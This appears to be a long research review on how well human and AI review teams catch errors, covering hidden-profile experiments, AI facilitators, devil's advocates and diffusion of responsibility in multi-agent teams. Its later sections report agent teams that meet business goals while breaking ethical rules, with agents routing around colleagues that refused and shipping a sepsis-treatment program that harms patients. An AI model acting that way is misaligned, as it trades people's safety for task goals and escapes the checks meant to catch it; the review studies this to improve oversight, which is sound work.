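Reviewers might learn to recognise planted errors and save their effort for those. Yin and colleagues reply that a reviewer generally has to check the AI's output to discover that it is wrong, and that old AI mistakes are especially convincing because they are real. Their argument is weaker for errors invented for the purpose, which may share a recognisable style. In code review, someone may also remember an old bug or find its fix in the project's history.

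A more serious problem is that practice on one type of error may not help people catch others. Becker and colleagues had students search for two different letters. When all the planted targets were one letter, students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Planting a letter helped somewhat even when it made up only 20% of the planted targets, so a varied set should work better than a uniform one. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students did not search more of the display but looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the result. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* similarly found that adding less important targets was a poor way to help people find the important ones.

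If a software team plants only simple mistakes, such as misspelled variable names, reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at finding security holes. The measured catch rate would also be too high. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but only half of real ones. If they found 30 real errors, the team would estimate that ten others got through, when the actual number was 30. Planting old AI mistakes can also inflate the catch rate, because the team can use only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. A team could make its estimate more realistic by including bugs that passed review and were found only after release.

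Plants also have drawbacks. They made up between a sixth and a quarter of the displays in the first two of Becker and colleagues' experiments. That is far more extra work than most reviewers would accept, and nobody has shown that a much smaller share would help as much. In earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. A software team must also remove every plant that its reviewers miss, or the planted bugs will remain in the product.

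## Warnings that one member holds and the group never uses

A checker can notice a warning sign and still not help the team, either because they never mention it or because it changes nobody's mind. Psychologists study this loss with tasks called hidden profiles, which a group can solve only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Most of the evidence comes from groups of people, but newer experiments use all-AI groups or groups of people with an AI moderator. None of these experiments includes an AI checker that holds warnings of its own and has to convey them to a human.

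### A release that looks safe to everyone

Suppose two engineers and an AI reviewer must decide whether a change to a payment system is safe to release. All three have the same four reassuring facts: the tests pass, the change is small, its author is experienced, and a similar change caused no trouble last month. Each also has two warnings that the others don't. The AI, for example, has found that the new code rounds amounts differently and that no test covers refunds. If every fact counts equally, each member has four reasons to release the change and two not to, but the team as a whole has four reasons to release it and six not to.

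Nobody has been careless, but all three would vote to release the change. The usual way of estimating a team's potential, which is to merge the members' separate verdicts, also misses this loss. This nominal group would release the change too, because all three verdicts are approvals. The right baseline here is a checker who has all ten facts from the start.

### Why shared facts dominate a discussion

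Garold Stasser and William Titus explained the problem as one of sampling. People rarely say everything they know in a discussion, and a fact comes up only if somebody who knows it remembers it and mentions it. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. A fact known to n people then comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Lorge and Solomon used this formula for groups solving puzzles, but here it applies to facts instead of solutions. If p is 0.3, a fact that all three checkers know comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

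In the payment example, the checkers would mention an average of 2.6 of the four reassuring facts and 1.8 of the six warnings, so the discussion would sound mildly reassuring. Afterwards, each checker would know the four reassuring facts and their own two warnings, and would have heard 1.2 new warnings on average. A checker would know more warnings than reassuring facts only if at least three of the other members' four warnings came up, which happens only about 8% of the time. Even at p = 0.5, it happens less than a third of the time.

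Groups tend to discuss shared facts first (Larson, 1997, *Modeling the entry of shared and unshared information into group discussion*), so a meeting that ends early mostly leaves out unshared ones. People also tend to assume that others already know what they know (Westby and Riedl, 2022, *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*). Reputation may matter too, since *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people seem more capable to their colleagues when they mention facts that everybody knows. Experts and leaders, who need this boost less, bring up more unshared facts. A junior reviewer may therefore be the least likely to mention a warning that nobody else has seen.

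### How often groups fail

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and each rival had four. In some groups, everyone read the full descriptions. In the others, each student read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the eight positive ones, a different two for each member. The researchers told the students that other members of their group might have information they lacked.

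When every member had all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, the best candidate. When the facts were split among members, only 18% of the 38 groups did. All seven of those groups included at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

Discussion often increased support for the weaker candidate. When the facts were split so that each member's share favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Students in groups with split facts also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points afterwards, although most groups had known those points from the start.

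Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, so in some groups they gave two members facts that favoured B and two members facts that favoured C. Only two of these 17 groups chose A, compared with five of the 21 groups in which every member's facts favoured B. Disagreement between reviewers therefore offers little protection if none of them starts out near the right answer.

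*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. If that figure refers to odds, as such figures in meta-analyses usually do, about 33% of groups with a hidden profile would solve a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve.

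The meta-analysis also found that decisions depended more on how many of the available unshared facts came up than on how much of the discussion was spent on them. This suggests that getting every warning mentioned once matters more for a review team than stopping people from repeating the good news.

### Holding on to a first choice

Even a complete exchange of facts may not lead a group to the right answer. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants formed a preference from partial information and then read a transcript of a discussion containing all the facts. They still hardly ever solved the task, and they judged facts that supported their preference to be better than facts that contradicted it.

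In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) removed the group discussion. Participants chose among three candidates for a professorship using three lists of facts. Each list, read alone, favoured the wrong candidate.

| How people decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Alone, choosing after one list and again after all three | 4 of 16 (25%) |
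| Alone, choosing only after all three lists | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| In groups of three, each member having read one list and made a first choice | 1 of 15 groups (7%) |

The people in the first two rows had read the same facts by the end, and only an early choice caused the difference between 78% and 25%.

Each condition had few people, so these results allow only a rough division of the loss. If a group of three succeeded whenever at least one member worked out the answer, 1 − 0.22³ = 99% of groups would succeed when everyone saw all the facts and nobody made an early choice. With early choices, this falls to 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. The real groups succeeded 7% of the time. Early choices account for about 41 points of the loss. The other 51 come from what happens in the group, such as members leaving facts out or rejecting the right answer when somebody proposes it.

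This creates a problem for separate checks, because a human who reviews a change before seeing the AI's findings will probably form an opinion first. A team could ask each checker to list their observations, then wait to approve or reject the change until everyone has read all the lists. People could still form private opinions, but they wouldn't have to defend them.

### Groups of AI systems

AI systems might do well on these tasks because they can keep a list of facts in view and have no career to protect. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with 65 hidden-profile tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. All four know the same seven facts about the three possible destinations, and each also knows one fact that the others don't. Nobody tells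 the agents that their information differs. They discuss the choice in messages of one or two sentences and then vote.

The researchers ran the tasks with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. They also gave three of the tasks to people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| Who took part | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with full information |
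|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between people's first vote and their score with full information, and about 31% of the corresponding gap for GPT-4.1. The human sample was only 24 groups, so the comparison is rough.

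The 30% average also depends on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some. The loss would be smaller on an ordinary mix of decisions, where partial information often leads to the right answer.

Results varied widely between models. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents reached 67%, while groups of GPT-5-Nano agents gained nothing from talking. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone were not reliably better in groups. These models date from around 2025, and newer ones may do better.

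The agents' main difficulty was sharing their information. When the researchers made each agent disclose all its information in its first message on 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 98%. People are apparently different, since three-quarters of Faulmüller's participants who had made an early choice still chose wrongly when they had all the facts.

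Asking agents to disclose information worked less well than forcing them to. In separate tests on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 37% accuracy when the instructions told agents that their information might differ, and 47% when the instructions told them to share everything. Longer discussions didn't improve accuracy, which was 23% after 15 rounds of messages and 13% after 20. Bigger groups also tended to gain less from discussion. It added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven, although the researchers tested each of these sizes on only a few tasks.

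A simple procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two facts that mattered for the decision and give one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of three models from between 4% and 17% to between 73% and 80%. Code reviewers could easily do something similar, such as each writing down one reason not to merge a change before anyone approves it. It might not help people as much, because they hold firmly to early choices.

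### An AI that runs the discussion

Two large experiments tested whether an AI can help people pool what they know. In both, the AI was given only the conversation, without any extra facts or the right answer.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that recruited 1,475 people. Each of the 281 groups had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Five people in each group held different parts of a set of 30 facts, and every person's part favoured the same wrong city. Groups had either no help, a message asking everyone to share what they knew, a sixth person as facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, summarised the arguments and called on people who had been quiet.

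Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without it. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But their decisions did not improve. Only 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups. With 70 groups in each condition, the AI's true effect on that rate could plausibly range from a drop of about 23 points to a gain of about 6.

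More facts would not have been enough, because groups often failed to use the ones they had. Alsobay and colleagues scored each city by adding up the positive and negative facts the group mentioned. By this count, the best city was ahead in 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator. So at least 40% of these groups had discussed the evidence for the best city but still chose another. The scoring is strict, since people may reasonably care more about transport than about humidity. But choices depended more on facts about the city everyone had first favoured than on facts about the best city, which fits the idea that people hold on to first choices.

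*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit in a later experiment. In it, 138 groups of three people chose among candidates for a faculty job while OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately.

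All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with either kind of AI help, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. For the two kinds combined, the benefit could plausibly be from about 7 to 41 percentage points. Groups whose AI wrote to everyone mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups whose AI wrote privately mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than unaided groups, but made decisions as good as those of groups whose AI wrote to everyone.

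Better sharing probably explains only part of the 24-point gain. The AI may have mainly helped people agree. Groups counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so an unaided group in which two chose correctly counted as a failure. Groups with AI help were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether or not it was the best one. Some of the gain may therefore come from winning over a last dissenter, which could do harm in a safety review because that person may be the one with the warning.

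The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Starting preferences | All facts sheets favoured the same wrong city | Fact sheets favoured different candidates |
| How to recognise the best option | Weigh good and bad points | Count "exceptional" ratings |
| AI facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when it judged that it could help |
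| Correct without help | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with AI | 23% | 57% |

The task may matter as much as the AI. Participants in the hiring experiment knew that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so a group that shared enough facts could identify that candidate by counting. The city groups had no such rule and began with a common favourite. A review team that mostly agrees a change is fine, but has no agreed way to test this, looks more like the city groups, which the AI failed to help.

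An AI that kept track of who knows what might help a team more than one that only urges people to talk. Westby and Riedl built a statistical model of this kind from the recorded chats of 29 five-person teams solving a fictional art theft. In simulations, the model's accuracy in naming the culprit rose from 77% to 82% when it prompted members to share information at well-chosen moments, and to 79% when it prompted them at random moments. No people received these prompts, so their responses remain untested.

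### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group seems about to choose. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with people, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden.

An AI could take on the unpopular job of devil's advocate. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with groups that received recommendations from another AI system. Some versions of the devil's advocate challenged the majority's opinion, and others challenged the AI's recommendation. Those that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the AI. Their role is closer to human-AI oversight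 than a hiring task is, because they were meant to make people question a machine's output.

Most participants in the hiring experiment were also exposed to an AI devil's advocate, but always together with summaries and encouragement, so its effect on its own is unknown.

Among groups of AI agents, the effect of dissent depends on the model. When Li and colleagues instructed one of four agents to disagree with the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 and from 0% to 28% for GPT-5-mini, but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Dissent may help groups that agree too early and disrupt groups that already share information well. A team would have to find out which kind it is before adding a permanent dissenter.

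A devil's advocate also can't supply the missing facts unless it has them. Otherwise, it can only give other people a reason to mention what they know. In the payment example, an AI that argued against the release in general terms might prompt an engineer to mention a warning, or it might teach everyone to ignore the AI.

### How closely a safety review resembles these tasks

In a hidden-profile task, facts usually count about equally, so a larger number of reassurances outweighs a few warnings. In error checking, one warning can be enough. If any of the six warnings in the payment example would stop the release by itself, the team needs to mention only one. At p = 0.3, at least one is mentioned 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of the time.

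A single member's warning counts for more when that member can prove it. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, distinguish tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, like algebra problems, from matters of judgment, like jury decisions. An answer is demonstrable only if the group agrees on a method for reaching it and has enough information to apply that method, and at least one member knows the answer. Many software bugs meet these conditions, because a reviewer can write a test that fails. Whether a system is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgment, so a lone warning about it is easier to outvote.

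*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposes that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they think the evidence can prove an answer. A team that treats a review as a search for a definite fault might therefore share more information than one that treats it as a vote on whether the change seems fine.

In hidden-profile experiments, researchers also arrange the facts so that almost everything known to only one person contradicts the common view. In ordinary work, unshared facts often support that view, and leaving them out does no harm. The experiments therefore overstate the loss in an average review. They may be a better guide to the errors that get past a team, since many of those probably looked harmless given what everyone knew.

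In another respect, the experiments are too easy, because every fact the group needs is on somebody's sheet and participants have only a short list to go through. In a real review, nobody may have looked at the part of the system that will fail, so sharing what members know wouldn't reveal the problem. An AI can write down everything it noticed, but readers may miss the one item that matters in a long list. GPT-4o's messages in the city experiment averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators, and participants found them more distracting. People can't write down everything they know. A shared record of past decisions might help, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

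A fact may also not look like a warning to the person who knows it. Suppose an engineer knows that a large customer still sends payment files in an old format, and the AI knows that the change removes support for that format. Neither sees anything alarming, so telling them to share all concerns would not bring out either fact. The AI could instead list what the change assumes, including that nobody uses the old format, and ask the engineer whether each assumption is true. The engineer would then only have to recognise a false statement, rather than guess which of the many things they know about the company's customers might matter.

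## Coordination costs and checks that nobody owns

In the payment example, somebody on the team knew each fact that mattered. A review can also fail because nobody has the job of looking where the error is. Suppose eight reviewers each check a different part of an eight-part program. One part sends amounts in dollars, and another expects cents. Each part does what its own description requires, so both reviewers rightly approve their parts, and customers pay a hundredth of what they owe. Eight parts form 28 pairs that could clash this way, and no reviewer is assigned to check any pair. Any of the eight reviewers might have caught the error by reading the whole program, so the miss counts as a coordination loss in Steiner's equation.

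Reviewers can guard against such errors by keeping each other informed, but that takes time. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is three for a team of three and 36 for a team of nine. If every pair talks for 15 minutes a day, each member of the smaller team loses half an hour of an eight-hour day, or 6%, and each member of the larger team loses two hours, or 25%. Sending everything through one manager cuts the number of pairs that must talk in a team of nine from 36 to eight, but two members then learn of a clash only if the manager notices it.

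Dividing the work also makes it easy to assume that a problem is someone else's. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people fail to act on a problem because others could. Nyilasy and colleagues imagine a bank where an AI and a loan officer have been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The officer followed the workflow, the vendor argues that the AI only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't find any single decision that caused the harm.

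Most of the evidence on these problems comes from studies of people playing video games with an AI or of teams made up entirely of AI systems, some of which stood in for people.

### An AI player joins the team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested whether a skilled machine improves a human team. Participants had one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe in a Nintendo Switch game. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes 110 two-person teams that played 12 rounds. Two teams shared each screen and had to avoid running into each other. After the sixth round, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. On its own, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of people beat it.

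In the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The difference halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, the AI reduced the number of ingredients a team collected by about three, or 4%.

Even in the last round, these teams probably scored below their potential, because they had a stronger player than before. If individual scores added up, replacing an average person with the AI would raise a team's score about 9%, from 12.8 to 13.9. By that standard, the teams fell about 15% short in the first round and 8% short in the last. This estimate is rough, since players interfere with each other and their scores may not add up.

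After the AI joined, teams with low or medium skill lost the most, while the most skilled teams collected slightly more. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* suggests that skilled teams had routines that helped them adjust to the new player. It also reports that people with an AI teammate were worse at anticipating each other's movements and collided more often. Lower trust in the team and reduced effort also contributed to the loss, and 84% of people preferred a human teammate even though the whole team shared the bonus.

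Any new teammate might disrupt a team for a while. *Pre-Analysis Plan for “AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge”* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) accounted for this by assigning a third of teams an AI, a third a new human and a third no change. The 8% drop is relative to unchanged teams, so it includes any disruption a new human would also have caused. But Kogut told Harvard Business Review that only an AI newcomer also slowed the all-human team playing next to its own. These neighbouring teams accounted for half of the two teams' combined loss.

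Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) describes another experiment, in which researchers at the University of Newcastle matched an AI's skill to that of human players in a game like Pong. Pairs of people still did better than human-AI pairs, which also suggests a coordination problem.

Code reviewers don't bump into each other, and an AI reviewer can explain in writing what it has checked, which the game's AI could not. The experiment's clearest lesson for oversight teams may be that a trial of only a few days could make an AI checker look worse than it will be once people are used to it.

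### Simulated partners and named approvers

Kotalwar and colleagues studied coordination in a shared workspace, where an AI agent answered questions about archaeological data with up to two partners. The partners stood in for humans, but they ran on the same language model as the agent, DeepSeek V3.2. One partner's instructions emphasised data analysis, and the other's emphasised interpreting the question and the evidence. The researchers ran 38 tasks three times in each of 13 arrangements, for 1,482 sessions, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

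| Team | Average score (standard error) | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 (0.05) | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 (0.06) | 3.5 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 (0.07) | 3.5 |
| Agent and both partners | 0.63 (0.06) | 6.1 |
| Both partners, approvers assigned in advance | 0.64 (0.06) | 6.5 |
| Both partners, shared memory | 0.69 (0.06) | 15 |
| Both partners, shared memory and approvers chosen by the team | 0.76 (0.05) | 18 |

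One task was to identify the century in which copper first peaked. The data analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to wait for it. The agent smoothed the data, found a later peak and answered the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th.

The best-scoring arrangement made such requests harder to ignore. Before starting, the team wrote a shared record of who knew what, who would do what and what evidence the answer needed. It also decided which actions needed approval and who would give it. The named approver had to accept or reject each such action before it took effect. On the copper question, the analyst's check now came before the agent edited the answer, and the team got it right.

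All this tripled the number of messages, from 6.1 to 18, while the number of other actions hardly changed. Language models can exchange 18 messages in minutes, but people might not read them all.

The differences in scores are also uncertain. Adding two partners lowered the average by 0.08, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.08 if the two averages are independent. The gain of 0.13 from shared memory and approvers is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. The best team's lead of 0.05 over the agent alone is even less certain. Because every arrangement was tested on the same 38 tasks, comparing scores task by task could give more precise estimates.

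The simulated partners are a bigger limitation. One model played everyone, so the partners had different instructions but no knowledge the agent lacked, and the team had little to gain from them. They also saw only their own past actions, while the agent saw everyone's, which could have caused some of the poor coordination. A real archaeologist would know more, but might also be busy, tired or reluctant to object.

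Like the forecasters and recruiters, the team had to settle on a single answer, so an extra member could do more harm there than in error checking.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Two other studies used teams of AI agents with no simulated humans. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared lone agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical rules. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the rules less closely. When some agents in a consulting team refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. But refusals by lone agents explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores, and most of the difference remained when the researchers compared only the proposals that answered the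 client's request.

Several of the same researchers then looked for causes and remedies. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested each program on the records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

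No program could both stay within budget and catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases. The budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients, so a program that stayed within it could catch at most half of the cases. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, so agents could raise it by spending more.

In some runs, a lone agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. These eight agents could not message each other. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table gives the number of percentage points by which each arrangement beat the ordinary team's safety score:

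| Model | Lone agent | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 54 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 16 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 7 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 19 |

Ordinary teams scored 35 to 59 points below a lone agent with three of the five models, and 1 to 5 points below with the other two. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another, building a news recommender, where its gap was 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

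### Why review failed and a safety lead worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three ways for agents to review each other's work: using separate reviewers, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped a great deal with Mythos Preview and somewhat with Opus 4.7, but not reliably with the other models.

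Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap either, and neither did telling agents to report concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead usually worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any file. Results were most reliable when the manager also wrote safety requirements for the whole program and gave them to every agent.

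The safety lead may have succeeded where reviewers failed because it had more authority. A reviewer could send back one part, but the failure might appear only when all eight ran together, and the cause might be in a part that another agent had already approved. The lead could run the whole program and fix any part of it.

Some of the improvement may come from mentioning safety more often. To allow for this, the researchers also tested a lone agent given two extra sentences that made it responsible for the system's safety. Teams with both a lead and a document scored between the two lone agents, close to the one with the extra sentences. Their advantage over the ordinary lone agent in the table is therefore not good evidence that a team is safer than one agent.

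The safety score also ignores false alarms. A program that treats all 100 patients catches every sepsis case but costs $4,000 per patient and treats 72 people who don't have sepsis. Ordinary teams may have missed more cases partly because they gave more weight to the budget, which was one of their two goals. So the gap of up to 59 points is a poor guide to how many more bugs a team would miss in code review, where finding one bug doesn't normally prevent finding another.

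### How much diffusion of responsibility explains

To find out why teams scored lower, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to check the record of each run for three things: whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, ordinary teams did each of these less often than lone agents, even though each team had nine agents who could have done them.

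The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups disappears when runs with the same behaviour are compared. Across 1,054 runs, lone agents scored 24.1 points higher than ordinary teams on average. The analysis adds the three behaviours one at a time:

| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 |
| Testing | 18.4 |
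| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

The three behaviours together account for (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1 = 84% of the gap. The largest drop comes from the last step, which suggests that getting someone to notice a problem is not enough. But the steps are hard to separate, because an agent can't fix harm that nobody has discovered. The estimate is also imprecise, and the behaviours could plausibly account for anything from 11 to 30 points.

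The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so working in a team caused the lower scores. Because they did not assign the behaviours, something else could have led to both more fixes and better scores. The model that labelled the behaviours also had each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation from the record.

The term "diffusion of responsibility" may also suggest the wrong motive. An agent that checks only its own part may be following instructions, as developers train agents to do. Srinivasan and colleagues call this sensible behaviour in itself, since an agent that goes beyond its task can cause other harm. The result is the same as when people leave a problem to each other, but the remedy may be easier for AI agents because someone can change their instructions.

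Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap between lone agents and teams on the news recommender task. The agents had to write a program that picks 50 articles from a set of 90, half of which was misinformation. The picks were supposed to attract at least five million views and contain no more than 5% misinformation. Lone agents again did better than teams, by 12.4 points, but the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

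A safety lead alone raised the teams' average score by only 1.5 points, and with Opus 4.1 the score fell by almost 6. The document alone added 5.3 points, and the two together added 8.5, about two-thirds of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document works by making every agent more cautious about its own part. If so, it can help even when nobody notices that the finished program is harmful, whereas a safety lead has to notice the harm before fixing it.

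### What carries over to teams with people

When programmers at Meta ask a whole team to review their code, each member may expect a colleague to do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a trial of named responsibility with 12,500 programmers there, though the reviewers did not have AI partners. For half of the programmers, whenever they asked only a team, software added a named reviewer chosen at random from the three people it rated most suitable.

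Naming a reviewer cut the time that changes spent waiting for or undergoing review by 11.6%, but made no significant difference to how long reviewers spent looking at each change. There is therefore no sign that named reviewers read more carefully, and the experiment did not measure how many bugs they caught. The Berlin experiments suggest that people check more when they also expect feedback on their own results.

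A small pilot shows how teams working with AI can fail to check its output. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to write a paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, but the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Much of the work happened in private AI sessions that teammates could not see. Two teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

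The missing records don't prove that nobody checked those 27 outputs, because the observers may have been too busy to log every decision. No team worked without AI, so the deadline alone could explain the rush. About half an hour in, one team stopped using AI to design its experiment, a simple safeguard at the stage where a mistake would do the most harm.

An AI reviewer and a human reviewer could easily both skip the same check. If the AI is instructed to review the changed files, it may never test how they work with the rest of the program. The human may see "AI review passed" and assume that it did. Adding a list of what the AI did not check would take little effort and might prevent this misunderstanding, but someone would still need to be assigned to check the items on the list.

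Naming an owner for a check probably changes an AI's behaviour for a different reason than it changes a person's. An AI made safety lead has new instructions and can start testing at once, but a person given the title without extra time may leave the whole-program test undone along with other neglected tasks. The experiments with AI teams therefore support giving one member the responsibility and the authority, but they can't show how much time a person needs to do the job.

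### When the owner is wrong

Naming an owner for a check can also make a team worse at catching errors. Suppose nobody owns the whole-program check, and each of nine members has a 3% chance of catching a problem there. If their chances are independent, the team catches it 1 − 0.97⁹ = 24% of the time. An owner who catches it 80% of the time would do much better, even if everyone else stopped looking. But if each member had a 20% chance, the team would catch the problem 87% of the time without an owner, and naming that same owner would lower the rate to 80% if the others stopped looking.

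The owner may also dismiss warnings that are correct. Suppose a human owner and an AI each catch 80% of errors independently. Together they find 96%, but 16 of those 96 points are errors that only the AI found. If d is the share of these that the owner wrongly dismisses, then

team catch rate = 80% + 16% × (1 − d)

An owner who dismisses a tenth of the AI's flags lowers the team's catch rate to about 94%. Dismissing half lowers it to 88%, and dismissing all of them lowers it to 80%, which makes the AI useless.

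If the owner couldn't dismiss warnings, the team would avoid this loss but would have to act on every false alarm. A compromise is to send dismissed warnings about serious harm to a second person. If the owner wrongly dismisses half of the warnings about errors that only the AI caught, and the second person reinstates half of those, the team catches 92% of errors. Ideally, the second person would see the AI's evidence before the owner's verdict, since people tend to stay close to the first judgment they see.

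A human owner may become too cautious if they expect the extra blame that Nyilasy and colleagues found for humans with AI partners. They might block sound changes, especially if nobody tracks the harm caused by delays. Tracking only the errors an owner let through would make this worse, so a company should also track how many of the changes they blocked turned out to be fine.

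## Whether adding AI raises or lowers the overall catch rate

Adding an AI can make the humans on a team less careful, but it also catches errors they would have missed. The evidence on which effect is bigger comes from people working with machines, usually one person with one AI system. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, but usually not as well as the AI's output would allow. Wrong advice can turn the gain into a loss, but the largest trial shows a clear gain.

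### Better than the human, worse than the better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Pairs did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

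The second comparison depended heavily on which member was stronger:

| Stronger member when working alone | Pair compared with the better member | Pair compared with the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 | +0.46 (the same comparison) |
| AI | −0.54 | +0.74 |

The pair beat the human alone in both rows. When the AI was stronger, the average pair was 0.74 above the human and 0.54 below the AI, which is 58% of the way from the human's level to the AI's.

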